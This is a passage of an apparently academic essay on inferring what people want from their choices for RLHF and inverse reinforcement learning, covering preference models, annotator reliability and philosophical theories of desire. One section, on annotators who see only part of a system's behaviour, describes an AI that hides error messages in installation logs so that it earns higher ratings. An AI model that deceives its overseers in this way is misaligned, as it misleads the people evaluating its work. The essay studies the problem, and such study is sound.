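P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [ exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ]

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β set to 1.

Developers choose the reward model that makes the recorded answers most probable. Each answer therefore counts in favour of the response that the annotator picked. Only differences in reward affect these probabilities, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing.

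Some newer methods skip the reward model but keep the human model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain how this works in direct preference optimization (DPO). If τ is the strength of the penalty in the last stage, the best possible language model gives each response a probability proportional to its earlier probability times exp(r/τ). One can turn this around and write the reward in terms of the two probabilities:

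r(x, y) = τ log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on x

Here π is the new language model and π_ref the earlier one. The last term cancels when an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts π to make the annotators' answers as probable as possible.

Paired comparisons solve one problem with the Boltzmann rule. The observer knows exactly which two options the annotator had, so he doesn't have to guess at a list of alternatives or worry about near-duplicates in it, such as the red and blue buses. But the annotator is answering a question about two pieces of text she will probably never use, not choosing one for herself, so her answer may not show that she wants the one she picks.

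### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

Researchers also use RLHF to train robots and game-playing programs, by having annotators compare short clips of their behaviour. Suppose two clips each show two minutes of the woman's drive to work. In one she drives towards the office, and in the other directly away from it. She loses one point per minute, so both clips have a total reward of −2. An observer who applies the Bradley–Terry formula to those totals expects annotators to split evenly, but most people would surely pick the first clip.

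Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that nearly all earlier work had assumed that annotators compare summed reward. They propose that people instead compare regret, here meaning the reward that the decisions in a clip threw away:

regret(clip) = Σ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

V* is the best total reward available from a state, and Q* is the total reward from taking a particular action and then acting optimally. The first clip has a regret of 0. In the second, the driver wastes two minutes and will need two more to get back to where she started, so the regret is 4. With these regrets, the Boltzmann rule gives a 98 per cent chance that an annotator picks the first clip.

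The two measures also differ when luck affects the outcome. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high summed reward, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision.

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them the rewards in a delivery game played on a grid. Reaching the destination earned a reward of 50, hitting a sheep carried a penalty of 50, and each move carried a small penalty. Regret predicted people's choices between clips better than summed reward did, and the rewards inferred with the regret model led to better play.

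They also prove that unlimited answers based on regret would determine which policies are optimal, while answers based on summed reward might not. For example, adding two points a minute to the driver's rewards would give her a reason never to arrive, but comparing the total rewards of clips of equal length can't reveal that change.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) asks what happens if people answer by regret and the observer thinks they are adding up rewards. He will take the negative of each step's regret for its reward. Ignoring discounting, that quantity is

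R(s, a) + E[V*(s′)] − V*(s)

which is potential shaping with V* as the potential. If Miriam compares records of single steps in her winter, the observer will infer a reward of 0 for getting vaccinated, −5 for going without and 0 for having flu, so he will again miss her fear of flu.

### Fitting people to the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit a model of choice instead of correcting the model. They taught all participants the rewards in the delivery game, then tested several ways of getting them to compare clips by summed reward or by regret.

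In one experiment, 39 people saw each clip's summed reward, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use the figures, but each group's answers fitted the choice model based on the figure they saw better than the control group's did (p < 0.01 for each). This shows that such influence is possible, but it is not a practical method, because a developer who could display the true figures would not need to ask annotators.

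A second experiment trained people to calculate either regret or summed reward themselves, with ten people in each group and 50 pairs of clips per person. Both groups' answers again moved towards the intended model (p < 0.01). Training in regret also improved the inferred rewards, but training in summed reward did not, perhaps because summed reward leaves more of the reward function undetermined. When the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another, only the summed-reward training carried over. They suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game had exhausted people. Merely rewording the question had significant effects for some models in some settings.

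In these experiments, people had the same assigned rewards but gave different answers depending on their training and what was on the screen. The likelihood of an answer therefore depends on how the researcher asks for it as well as on what the annotator wants. The experiments cannot show whether such training would change what people themselves want, since the researchers assigned the rewards.

The choice between the regret and summed-reward models matters less for most chatbots. If a response is a single step, its regret is V*(x) − r(x, y), and V*(x) is the same for both responses, so the two models give the same probabilities. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the difference to matter more when people judge longer tasks.

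Annotators who judge single responses may still answer a different question from the one the developer has in mind. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system overrode their own judgements to teach it the norms they thought it should have. Such answers may be poor evidence of what an annotator would like an AI system to do for her, even if they are excellent evidence of what she thinks it should do.

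### When the annotator misjudges what happened

An annotator can fully understand the question and still be wrong about what the AI system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues studied annotators who see only part of the system's behaviour. They assume the annotator forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, then chooses by the Boltzmann rule based on the reward she expects given that belief.

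Suppose, for example, that an annotator reads the logs of two failed attempts to install software. The error messages appear in the first log, but the system suppressed them in the second attempt. She values a working installation at 4 and a failed one at 0 (all numbers here are invented), and doesn't care how tidy the log is. She thinks a log without errors means a 90 per cent chance of success, so the second attempt looks worth 3.6 to her and the first 0. With β = 1, she picks the second 97 per cent of the time.

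An observer who assumes that she knew both attempts had failed can't explain this by a desire for working software. After enough such answers, he will conclude that she values hidden errors 3.6 more than visible ones, and a system trained on his conclusion will hide its errors. An observer who knows what she believed will solve 0.9w = 3.6 and conclude that a working installation is worth 4 to her. As when Sam mistook the wasabi for avocado, her choice is evidence that she wanted what she thought she was getting.

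Lang and colleagues prove that when the first observer's method produces a policy that isn't optimal, that policy makes annotators overestimate its performance by more than an optimal policy would, sacrifices some real performance to stop them underestimating it, or does both. A system that fills the log with reassuring detail at the expense of the task fails in the second way.

Even knowing the annotator's beliefs exactly may not be enough to infer her desires. Suppose a working installation is worth 5 to her, a hidden failure −9, and a visible failure still 0. The clean log then looks worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9, which is again 3.6. The observer can never tell from comparisons between these two logs whether she is indifferent to hidden failures or dreads them. The observer would need answers she gave while holding different beliefs, for instance after trying the software herself.

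Nobody knows an annotator's beliefs exactly. In 2025, Lang and Patrick Forré proposed a weaker requirement in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. The observer's model only has to "cover" the annotator's beliefs, roughly meaning that it can represent every distinction that affects her judgement. They suggest that the internal representations of a large AI model might be rich enough, but describe the proposal as preliminary.

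The approach also needs an independent way to check the beliefs it attributes to the annotator. Otherwise a developer could dismiss any answer he disliked by assuming that she had misunderstood, and her answers alone would not prove him wrong.

### Answers without a settled preference

So far we have assumed that the annotator wants something, but survey researchers have long known that people also answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated. Psychologists have since found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations come to mind.

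Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for both effects in annotators' ratings. They found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 57 per cent of these inconsistent cases as "non-attitudes", with no preference behind them, and 32 per cent as preferences constructed on the spot. They based this classification partly on the content, so their finding that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude is close to true by definition. PRISM also collects scores for several models, so an annotator may have scored the same greeting differently because they were comparing it with different rivals.

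Their test of wording is more convincing. It used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which Americans rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 281 cases, the same annotator rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One annotator rated a request for steps to override a reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. However, the test used only three pairs, and a single researcher judged them equivalent.

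In the paper's simulated votes, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Five annotators at a time judged each prompt, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. To measure inconsistency, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They then divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

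This measure compares ratings of different prompts, not two ratings of the same prompt. Suppose five prompts mention weapons, ranging from a question about museum rifles to a request for bomb-making instructions. A careful annotator might rate their harm at 5, 30, 60, 80 and 100, while another gives 90 to anything that mentions a weapon. If the two annotators' other ratings vary equally, the second counts as more consistent and also sees more harm. So the measure could produce the reported pattern even if every annotator had firm opinions.

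The 18.6 per cent figure is also unclear. The appendix reports 17 reversals when only the more consistent annotators vote and 11 when only the less consistent do. *PluriHarms* has 150 prompts, so the figure may be the sum of the two, in which case filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the result for about 11 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

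### Choices that people don't remember making

In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice, and many explained a choice they had never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether this effect, known as choice blindness, occurs among annotators.

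Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of these choices, the next page showed the rejected response, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify their choice. They pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9 per cent), and 39 of the 50 people never did. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the rejected response, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

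Wu concludes that annotators' preferences are partly produced by how researchers ask for them. But the swaps came after the choices, so they don't show that the original choices lacked reasons. In 69 of the 182 undetected swaps, the justification described the response the person had chosen. In 42 it described the substitute, and in 71 it was too vague to trace to either. So 62 per cent of the traceable justifications reflected the original choice, which suggests that many people had reasons and remembered them without noticing the swap.

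The study has other limits. The page showed only one response, while annotation websites often show both, and ordinary annotators don't usually have to write justifications. Language models did most of the coding, with some manual checks. Wu's confidence interval for the rate of missed swaps, 86 to 94 per cent, appears to treat the 200 swaps as independent, although each person contributed four.

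### How much do empty answers matter?

If an annotator would have been equally likely to pick either response regardless of what she wanted, her answer has zero weight as evidence of her desires. Discovering this is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it removes the reason to infer a preference from her answer without giving a reason to infer the opposite preference. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate category for such answers, so it treats someone with no opinion as someone who values both responses equally.

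Random answers mostly make preferences look weaker. Suppose annotators with a real preference pick the better response 90 per cent of the time, which implies a reward difference of log 9, or 2.2. If 30 per cent of all answers are coin tosses, the better response will win 78 per cent of comparisons and the inferred difference will fall to 1.3, though the order will still be right. But if half of all answers instead follow some feature of the wording that favours the worse response, the better one will win only 45 per cent of the time. The observer will then get the order wrong, and adding more annotators will make him more confident in the wrong order.

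Wu's experiment on reward models shows how hard random errors can be to notice. He reversed a random share of the labels in a standard dataset before training. Reversing 10 per cent reduced accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected responses halved when he reversed 16 per cent of the labels for a small model, or 33 per cent for a larger one. Reversing the 30 per cent of labels with the narrowest gaps did far more damage than reversing the same number with the widest.

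Developers can give unreliable answers less weight, but they first have to decide which kinds of variation make an answer unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one response in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak but real preference for it. They object to treating this person like someone who has no view, or whose answer depends on the order of the responses.

### The inner rational agent

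Economists have argued about a similar problem. When people's choices depend on something that seems irrelevant, such as the order of dishes in a cafeteria, many behavioural economists treat the inconsistency as an error and try to work out what people would choose without it. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this approach models each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's actions. They argue that economists have given no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

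Suppose a customer takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, he may still feel more like having cake when he sees it first, and it is hard to say what mistake in reasoning he would be making. Removing his errors would therefore not necessarily leave a single ranking of cake and fruit.

The objection applies to most models of human choice in IRL. They condition the likelihood, P(a | s, R), on a fixed reward function and treat whatever that function can't explain as noise, temptation or false belief. If the customer has no fixed ranking, the program will still return one, and it may classify half of his lunch choices as mistakes.

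The best reply is that some preferences are stable across framings, and researchers can find out which. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it persists over time, survives changes of wording, predicts what the person does and fits their related attitudes. In *PluriHarms*, most ratings stayed reasonably stable when the prompts were reworded. When preferences are stable, a person's choices agree with each other, so an economist doesn't need to imagine an agent hidden behind them.

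Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden could accept all this, since they object to assuming a consistent preference where choices conflict. The reply therefore limits their objection but doesn't refute it. It supports inferring a reward for the reactor prompts from an annotator who gives them similar ratings, but not from the annotator who rated one 100 and the other 0.

Consistency alone doesn't show what a preference is about. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently, and so will one who makes the same mistake about clean logs every time. A woman who smokes every evening also chooses consistently, whether or not she wants to quit.

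## Desire as an appearance of value

Suppose an observer has overcome these difficulties and knows that the woman who smokes every evening really wants her cigarettes. Whether her desire is any reason to think that smoking is good for her depends on what a desire is.

According to an old thesis, known as the guise of the good, people can desire something only if they see some good in it. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, trace the thesis back at least to Plato. The thesis is about how things seem to the person who wants them, so it allows that what people want may be worthless or harmful.

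Seeing some good in a cigarette could mean believing that it is good in some way, or it could mean that the cigarette seems good, whatever the woman believes about it. *A puzzle for evaluation theories of desire* (Grzankowski, 2021) calls these the doxastic and perceptual versions of the view that desires are evaluations. The perceptual version, or evaluative-perception theory, treats a desire as an appearance of value, much like a wall's looking red.

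### Stampe, Oddie and Hawkins

The philosopher Dennis Stampe stated the theory in 1987 with the words "Desire is a kind of perception". On his view, when someone wants a thing, it seems to them that having it would be good. He was trying to explain why wanting something seems, by itself, to be a reason to pursue it.

A mere tendency to act does not seem to be a reason to act. In a thought experiment from Warren Quinn, a man turns on every radio within reach, although he neither enjoys it nor sees any point in it. In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, Graham Oddie compares him with a woman who turns on radios just as often because a playing radio seems good to her. Unlike the man, she acts in a way that makes sense from her own point of view. An observer who saw only which radios they turned on could not tell the two apart.

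Oddie extends the theory to aversion and indifference. Being averse to something is having it appear bad, and being indifferent to it is having it appear neither good nor bad. He takes no position on what value is. Desires might create value, as some philosophers think, value might be independent of desires, or nothing might be valuable, in which case every desire is an illusion.

David Velleman objected that a toddler wants juice long before she has the concept "good", so the juice can't seem good to her. Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, replies that it can seem good in a simpler way, because the toddler feels that reaching for it makes sense before she has any concept of goodness or of a reason. Hawkins calls this feeling an evaluative impression. Parents can then teach the word "good" by applying it first to juice, which the child already wants, and later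 to broccoli, which she doesn't.

Hawkins's theory is narrower than Oddie's. It covers only the desires people find themselves with, not those they reason their way to. She claims that these impressions strike people as reasons for acting but, unlike Oddie, doesn't claim that they are evidence of what is good.

### The argument from perception

Oddie's argument runs as follows:

1. If something appears to have a property, that is a reason to believe that it has the property, though other information can defeat the reason.
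2. To desire something is for it to appear good.
3. So a desire for something is a reason to believe that it is good, though other information can defeat the reason.

Few people would reject the first premise where the senses are concerned. Oddie supports the second by asking how anyone could have evidence about value. Logic requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, but this is consistent with nothing being better than anything else. To learn that pleasure is better than pain, people need other evidence, which can't consist only of beliefs about value, because those would need support too. Desires are a good candidate because they are distinct from such beliefs. A person can want something without believing it good, and can take a critic's word that a film is good without wanting to see it.

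Oddie admits that this argument is not decisive, since some emotions would also qualify. He has also lost confidence in an earlier argument that a desired thing seems to need pursuing, and that the good just is what needs pursuing. Even if two descriptions fit the same thing, the thing can appear to fit one without appearing to fit the other.

The argument doesn't determine how strong the evidence is, but an example with invented numbers shows how it would combine with a human model. Suppose that a woman desires 80 per cent of the things that would be good for her and 20 per cent of the things that would not. A desire then has a weight of log 4, or 1.4, in favour of its object being good for her. Suppose also that she chooses a thing nine times in ten if she wants it and one time in ten if she doesn't. One choice has a weight of log 9, or 2.2, as evidence that she wants the thing. As evidence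 that the thing is good for her, its weight is only

log [ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ] = log (0.74 / 0.26) ≈ 1.0

If she keeps making the same choice, the observer will become practically certain that she wants the thing, but the weight in favour of its being good for her cannot exceed 1.4. This assumes that the thing's value affects her choices only through her desire. A better human model can bring the observer closer to that limit but can't raise it.

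### Cravings that outlast a change of mind

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. A craving can persist in the same way. The woman may conclude that there is nothing good about smoking, and a cigarette may still seem good to her when her friend holds one out.

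The doxastic version has trouble with this case, because it implies that she both believes and disbelieves that there is something good about smoking. A defender could reply that she believes smoking is good in one respect, such as the pleasure, and bad overall. Hawkins discusses a harder case, from Gary Watson, in which an exhausted mother is bathing a baby that won't stop crying and for a moment wants to drown it. Hawkins thinks that the drowning itself seems good to the mother, although she never believes that it is. She is like someone who sees a half-submerged stick as bent while knowing that it is straight. On Hawkins's view, it would misdescribe the temptation to say that the mother only wants quiet and correctly believes that quiet would be good.

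The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look different in length, but looking at them ten times doesn't make it more likely that they are. Similarly, if a smoker's cravings all have the same cause, ten of them are hardly better evidence than one that smoking is good for her.

### Sorting the defeaters

Evidence that a desired thing is not good is a rebutting defeater, and evidence that it would have seemed good whether or not it was is an undercutting defeater. The last column of the table gives the reason for each classification.

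| Case | What the observer learns | Defeater | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of a harm | The girl who wants peanut butter is allergic to it | Rebutting | The allergy is a reason to think that eating it would be bad for her |
| Addiction | Nicotine has changed what the smoker craves | Undercutting | She would crave cigarettes whether or not smoking was good for her |
| Adaptive preference | A woman has no wish to study, in a country where no university admits women | Undercutting | She might have given up the wish even if studying would have been good for her |
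| False belief | Sam wants the paste on her spoon because she thinks it is avocado | Undercutting | Any paste that she took for avocado would have seemed good to her |
| Mood | A depressed man no longer wants to see his friends | Undercutting | Almost nothing seems good to him at the moment, whatever its value |

Oddie gives a purer example of undercutting, in which the woman who likes radios discovers that a demon implanted her desire. She now knows that playing radios would seem good to her whether or not it was good, but this gives her no reason to think it is bad.

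In real cases of addiction, people usually have both kinds of defeater. Nicotine's effect on a smoker's cravings undercuts them as evidence that smoking is good for him, and the evidence on lung cancer rebuts that conclusion. The difference is easier to see with coffee, because learning that a man is dependent on caffeine weakens the evidence that coffee is good for him but gives no reason to think that it harms him. His craving is still good evidence that a cup would relieve his headache.

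With adaptive preferences, the defeater undercuts evidence that something lacks value. On Oddie's theory, the woman's indifference is an appearance that studying would do nothing for her. An observer who knows where the indifference came from should set it aside, but shouldn't conclude that she would benefit from a degree, since she might have disliked university anyway. Not every adjustment to circumstances is a defeater. Someone who moves to a remote village for work and slowly comes to love it may have discovered something good about the place. The observer needs to know whether a person's tastes changed because they experienced what they had or because they couldn't get what they wanted.

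A false belief undercuts only those desires that depend on it, so Sam's mistake about the paste is no reason to doubt that avocado is good for her. A single fact can be a defeater of both kinds. If a man smokes only because he thinks it hardly affects his health, the harm it does is a reason to think that smoking is bad for him and also shows that his desire does not reflect that harm.

Low mood is the closest match to Pollock's red lamps, because it affects how nearly everything appears. But a passing state that changes a person's desires is not always a defeater. Hunger makes food seem better, and food really is better for someone who is hungry.

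In each of these cases, the observer has to judge how the desire would have differed if its object had been better or worse. He can check the apparent lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler, but he can check apparent value only against other desires, the person's considered judgements and general knowledge about what is good for people, all of which may be mistaken. So the theory makes clear what a defeater does but gives no way to find one from behaviour alone.

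### Are desires beliefs about reasons?

Alex Gregory defends a version of the doxastic view on which wanting to do something is believing that one has a reason to do it. In *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, Gregory (2018) argues that appearances are too unresponsive to reasoning to be desires. For example, someone can come to want to visit Tonga by looking into whether to go, but no amount of reasoning changes how long the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look.

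He adds that desires, unlike appearances, can be irrational. Suppose someone would rather go to a conference by train than by plane, would rather go by plane than stay home, and would rather stay home than go by train. These preferences are irrational, but a person to whom line A looked longer than line B, B longer than C, and C longer than A would only be experiencing an odd illusion.

McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, replies that Gregory makes desires too responsive to evidence. We expect people to give up a belief when they learn that it is false, but it isn't surprising if someone still wants a third coffee after concluding that it would make her sick. McCormack argues that this is because a desire depends on how a person represents its object, including how she imagines it. If the coffee drinker remembers that she has just brushed her teeth, she imagines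 the coffee mixed with mint, and it no longer seems good. Her reasoning changes the desire indirectly, by changing how she imagines the coffee.

Perception sometimes works this way too. In McCormack's example, two women look at a eucalyptus wood, where the young trees have round leaves and the mature ones have long leaves. One woman sees two species until the other explains the difference, and then she sees young and old trees of the same species.

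McCormack also proposes that the capacity to sense value has a lower threshold for bodily pleasures, which would explain why cravings for them so often resist correction. This is plausible, but the account is hard to test because it can explain either outcome of an argument against a desire. If the desire disappears, the argument changed how the person represented the object, and if it persists, the person's sense of value misfired. Gregory can also point out that some beliefs survive good evidence against them, so desires and beliefs differ in degree.

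McCormack's account seems weakest for desires that people reach by working out how to get something else. A bus ticket, for example, rarely seems good in a way that resembles perception. De Font-Reaulx's formula suggests that appearances supply the value an outcome has for its own sake, while reasoning supplies the value it gets from its effects. Gregory objects to separate theories for the two kinds of desire, but an observer already has to treat them differently. If Miriam's vaccine turned out not to work, this would undercut her desire for the injection but not her desire to avoid flu.

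Gregory's remaining objection is that the appearance theory wrongly implies that wanting something is evidence that it is good. If someone asks why you think a film is good, "because I want to see it" is a poor answer. On the appearance theory it should be a reasonable one, just as "because it looks red" is a reasonable answer when someone asks why you think a wall is red.

The objection has some force, but the answer may sound odd partly because the person is citing her own desire. Someone who wants to see a film has usually seen the trailer or read a review, and those are more useful to mention. Her desire can still be evidence for someone else. If a friend with good taste wants to see an obscure film, that is some reason to think it worth seeing, and an IRL program is likewise learning from someone else's desires. Gregory could accept this, because he thinks a desire is an opinion about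 what there is reason to do, and other people's opinions are evidence. The two theories therefore agree that desires can be evidence of value. On Gregory's theory, a desire adds no evidence if the observer already has all the information behind it and can judge that information equally well.

### Desires without appearances

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker argue that desires need not involve any evaluation. One of their objections to the appearance theory concerns standing desires, which people have even when they aren't thinking about them. Lauria and Deonna give the example of Romeo, who wants Juliet to fare well throughout his life, including while he is asleep. Nothing appears good to him then, so his desire can't be an appearance.

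The natural reply is that a standing desire is a disposition for something to appear good whenever one thinks of it. This concedes that some desires are not themselves appearances, but it keeps most of the argument about evidence, because Romeo's disposition would still be a reason to expect such appearances. The concession matters for IRL because a reward function mostly represents standing desires, such as a driver's dislike of tolls.

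Döring and Eker also deny that the radio cases support the theory. They argue that if the man's habit is baffling, it is just as baffling that a playing radio should seem good to someone. In their view, he lacks the wider pattern that comes with wanting something, such as a readiness to make plans around it. Oddie could reply that an odd desire may still give a person a reason from her own point of view, but Döring and Eker are right that the comparison doesn't prove that what the man lacks is an appearance of value.

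On a simpler theory, a desire is only a disposition to act. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By this definition, the man does want the radios on. Gregory observes that people are also disposed to squint in bright light and to trip when distracted, and that nobody thinks it rational to act on those dispositions. He concludes that the dispositional theory is incomplete because it doesn't explain why acting on desires is different.

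A disposition can still be evidence of value. A thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature because it varies with the temperature, even though nothing appears warm to the thermometer. Similarly, if people tend to pursue food, company and rest, and these are usually good for them, then their pursuit of something is some evidence that it is good. A defender of this view would need independent grounds for thinking that people are more disposed to pursue things that are good for them. The appearance theory also needed such grounds in the numerical example, because a desire that was equally likely whether or not its object was good would have a weight of zero, however vivid the appearance.

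### Could a coin do the same job?

Archer, in *Do Desires Provide Reasons?*, grants for the sake of argument that desires present their objects as good, but denies that they give reasons in the way perceptions do. He imagines sitting under a tree from which a half-broken branch is about to fall. Apart from any desire he may have, he has no reason to catch it or to let it drop. If he wants to catch it, he can reasonably decide to. If he has no desire either way and tosses a coin, he can just as reasonably do what the coin indicates. But a coin toss can't replace a perception in this way, because a person in a windowless room can't reasonably believe that it is raining because a coin came up heads.

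One might object that the coin works only because he already wants to do one thing or the other. Archer answers that this would be another difference between desire and perception. Suppose someone can see through a thin curtain that there is rain, snow or freezing rain outside, but not which. She can't reasonably settle on snow by reciting a counting rhyme.

Archer's cases may be too trivial to support his conclusion. When nothing depends on a decision, either option is reasonable even without a reason, so these cases can't show whether a desire provides one. If catching the branch would scratch his hand, a strong wish to catch it might make the scratch worth accepting, while a coin toss would not.

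Archer's argument is also about deciding what to do, whereas the argument from perception is about believing that something is good. A coin toss is no evidence about whether jazz is worth hearing. Whether a person's desire to hear jazz is evidence remains in dispute, and Archer's examples don't settle it because nobody in them is trying to find out what is good.

### If satisfying desires is what benefits people

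On a different view, people benefit from getting what they want because they want it. The smoker's choices are still evidence of her desire, but her desire makes the cigarette good for her, rather than being evidence of some further fact about what is good for her.

On this view, getting what one desires is itself a benefit, so undercutting is impossible. If the woman wants the radio on, turning it on benefits her, even if the desire came from the demon's chip. Many people find this hard to accept, and they have similar doubts about addiction and adaptive preferences. The view can allow that a desire is bad for someone overall, but only because satisfying it frustrates other desires, such as the smoker's wish to stay healthy.

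Some defenders therefore count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. This deals with the girl who wants peanut butter, provided she would stop wanting it once she knew about the allergy. But it also makes her actual desire defeasible evidence again, this time of what she would want if she knew more. An observer would have to ask much the same questions about ignorance and mood as before, but to learn what she would want instead of what is good.

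### Where a reward function fits

The reward function in an IRL model of a person fits the dispositional theory best. It is whatever combines with the person's beliefs to produce her actions, apart from noise and the other errors the model allows, which is close to Stalnaker's definition. A program watching the two people with the radios would assign them the same reward. An engineer who then gives a machine that reward function to maximise treats it as the desire-satisfaction view treats desires, because the machine has no other standard for what would be good for the person.

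A reward function fits the appearance theory poorly. Archer notes that someone on a diet can want a slice of cake and also want not to have it, without being irrational. A reward function combines these two desires into one number for eating the cake. If the number is close to zero, the person may hardly care about cake, or she may have two strong desires that almost cancel. The difference matters to an observer looking for defeaters, because evidence that undercuts her desire for the cake might leave her desire to refuse it intact. On Gregory's theory, the rewards would also have to change as the person learned more about her reasons, but most IRL models keep them fixed.

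*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences shouldn't have this central role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferentist" for the combined view that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying them as far as possible, and that AI systems should be aligned with them. They object that a ranking of options leaves out the concepts people use to evaluate them. A patient might prefer one doctor's answer because it was honest and another's because it was kind, but the ranking would record only which answers she preferred.

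Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Someone torn between careers in music and medicine may neither prefer one nor regard them as equally good, since a slightly higher salary in one would not settle the choice. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires people to have complete preferences that fit such a function.

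On their account, people construct preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not basic. Oddie would agree that desiring something doesn't by itself make it good, at least if value is independent of desire. But he gives some desires a more basic role as evidence, because people's beliefs about value get their support from them. If every preference came from a prior value judgement, it would be unclear what supported that judgement. The two positions are compatible if people construct their preferences between options partly from desires they did not construct.

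Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit the systems' social roles and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A system that planned meals for children might refuse to serve the girl peanut butter, however strongly she wanted it. Her desire would still be relevant, because a good meal planner considers what children like, but it would be one consideration among others. Such standards would limit the harm from mistaking a desire for a value, but the people negotiating them would still need evidence of what is good for children, and some of that evidence would come from what children want.

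## Models that can discount a choice

An object's red appearance stops being evidence that it is red if red lamps are shining on it. For a choice to stop being evidence of desire in the same way, the human model has to allow that the person may have been equally likely to make that choice whatever they wanted. The Boltzmann rule allows this only when β is zero, which makes every option equally likely. But many of the things that make a choice poor evidence, such as a craving or a habit, push the person toward a particular option.

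### One switch behind ten choices

The simplest model that works adds a hidden variable, *z*, with two settings. When *z* is 1, the person's choices track their wants, for example by the Boltzmann rule. When *z* is 0, something else produces the choices, with probabilities that don't depend on the person's wants. The observer can't see *z*, but gives the second setting a probability *q*. The probability of a series of choices is then

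P(a₁, …, aₙ | R) = (1 − q) × Π P(aᵢ | R) + q × Π P₀(aᵢ)

The symbol Π means that the probabilities of the separate choices are multiplied together. *z* = 0 is an undercutting defeater because the reward function *R* does not appear in the second product. If the observer learned that *z* was 0, every reward function would give the choices the same probability, so their weight would be zero. A single *z* covers the whole series, so a reason to discount one choice in this way is a reason to discount them all, as with Sam's spoonfuls from one jar.

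Under the plain Boltzmann rule, the smoker's ten cigarettes favoured the hypothesis that she wanted to smoke by about 22,000 to 1. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a craving drives all ten choices. If it does, she is 95 per cent likely to smoke each evening, whether or not she would rather abstain.

| Probability of ten cigarettes | If she prefers smoking | If she prefers abstaining |
|---|---|---|
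| Her choices track her wants (80 per cent) | 0.8 × 0.731¹⁰ = 0.0349 | 0.8 × 0.269¹⁰ = 0.0000016 |
| A craving drives them (20 per cent) | 0.2 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.1197 | 0.2 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.1197 |
| Total | 0.1546 | 0.1197 |

The ratio of the totals is about 1.3 to 1, which gives a weight of 0.26, compared with 10 under the plain rule. An observer who believed her at first, and put the odds that she wanted to abstain at 100 to 1, would still put them at about 77 to 1.

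The exact size of *q* matters much less than whether the evenings share one cause. Even if the chance of a craving were only 1 per cent, the odds would be no more than about 8 to 1. Someone who wants to abstain and has no craving has only a two-in-a-million chance of smoking ten times running, so even an unlikely craving is a far better explanation. If each evening instead had its own separate 20 per cent chance of a craving, the odds would be about 650 to 1.

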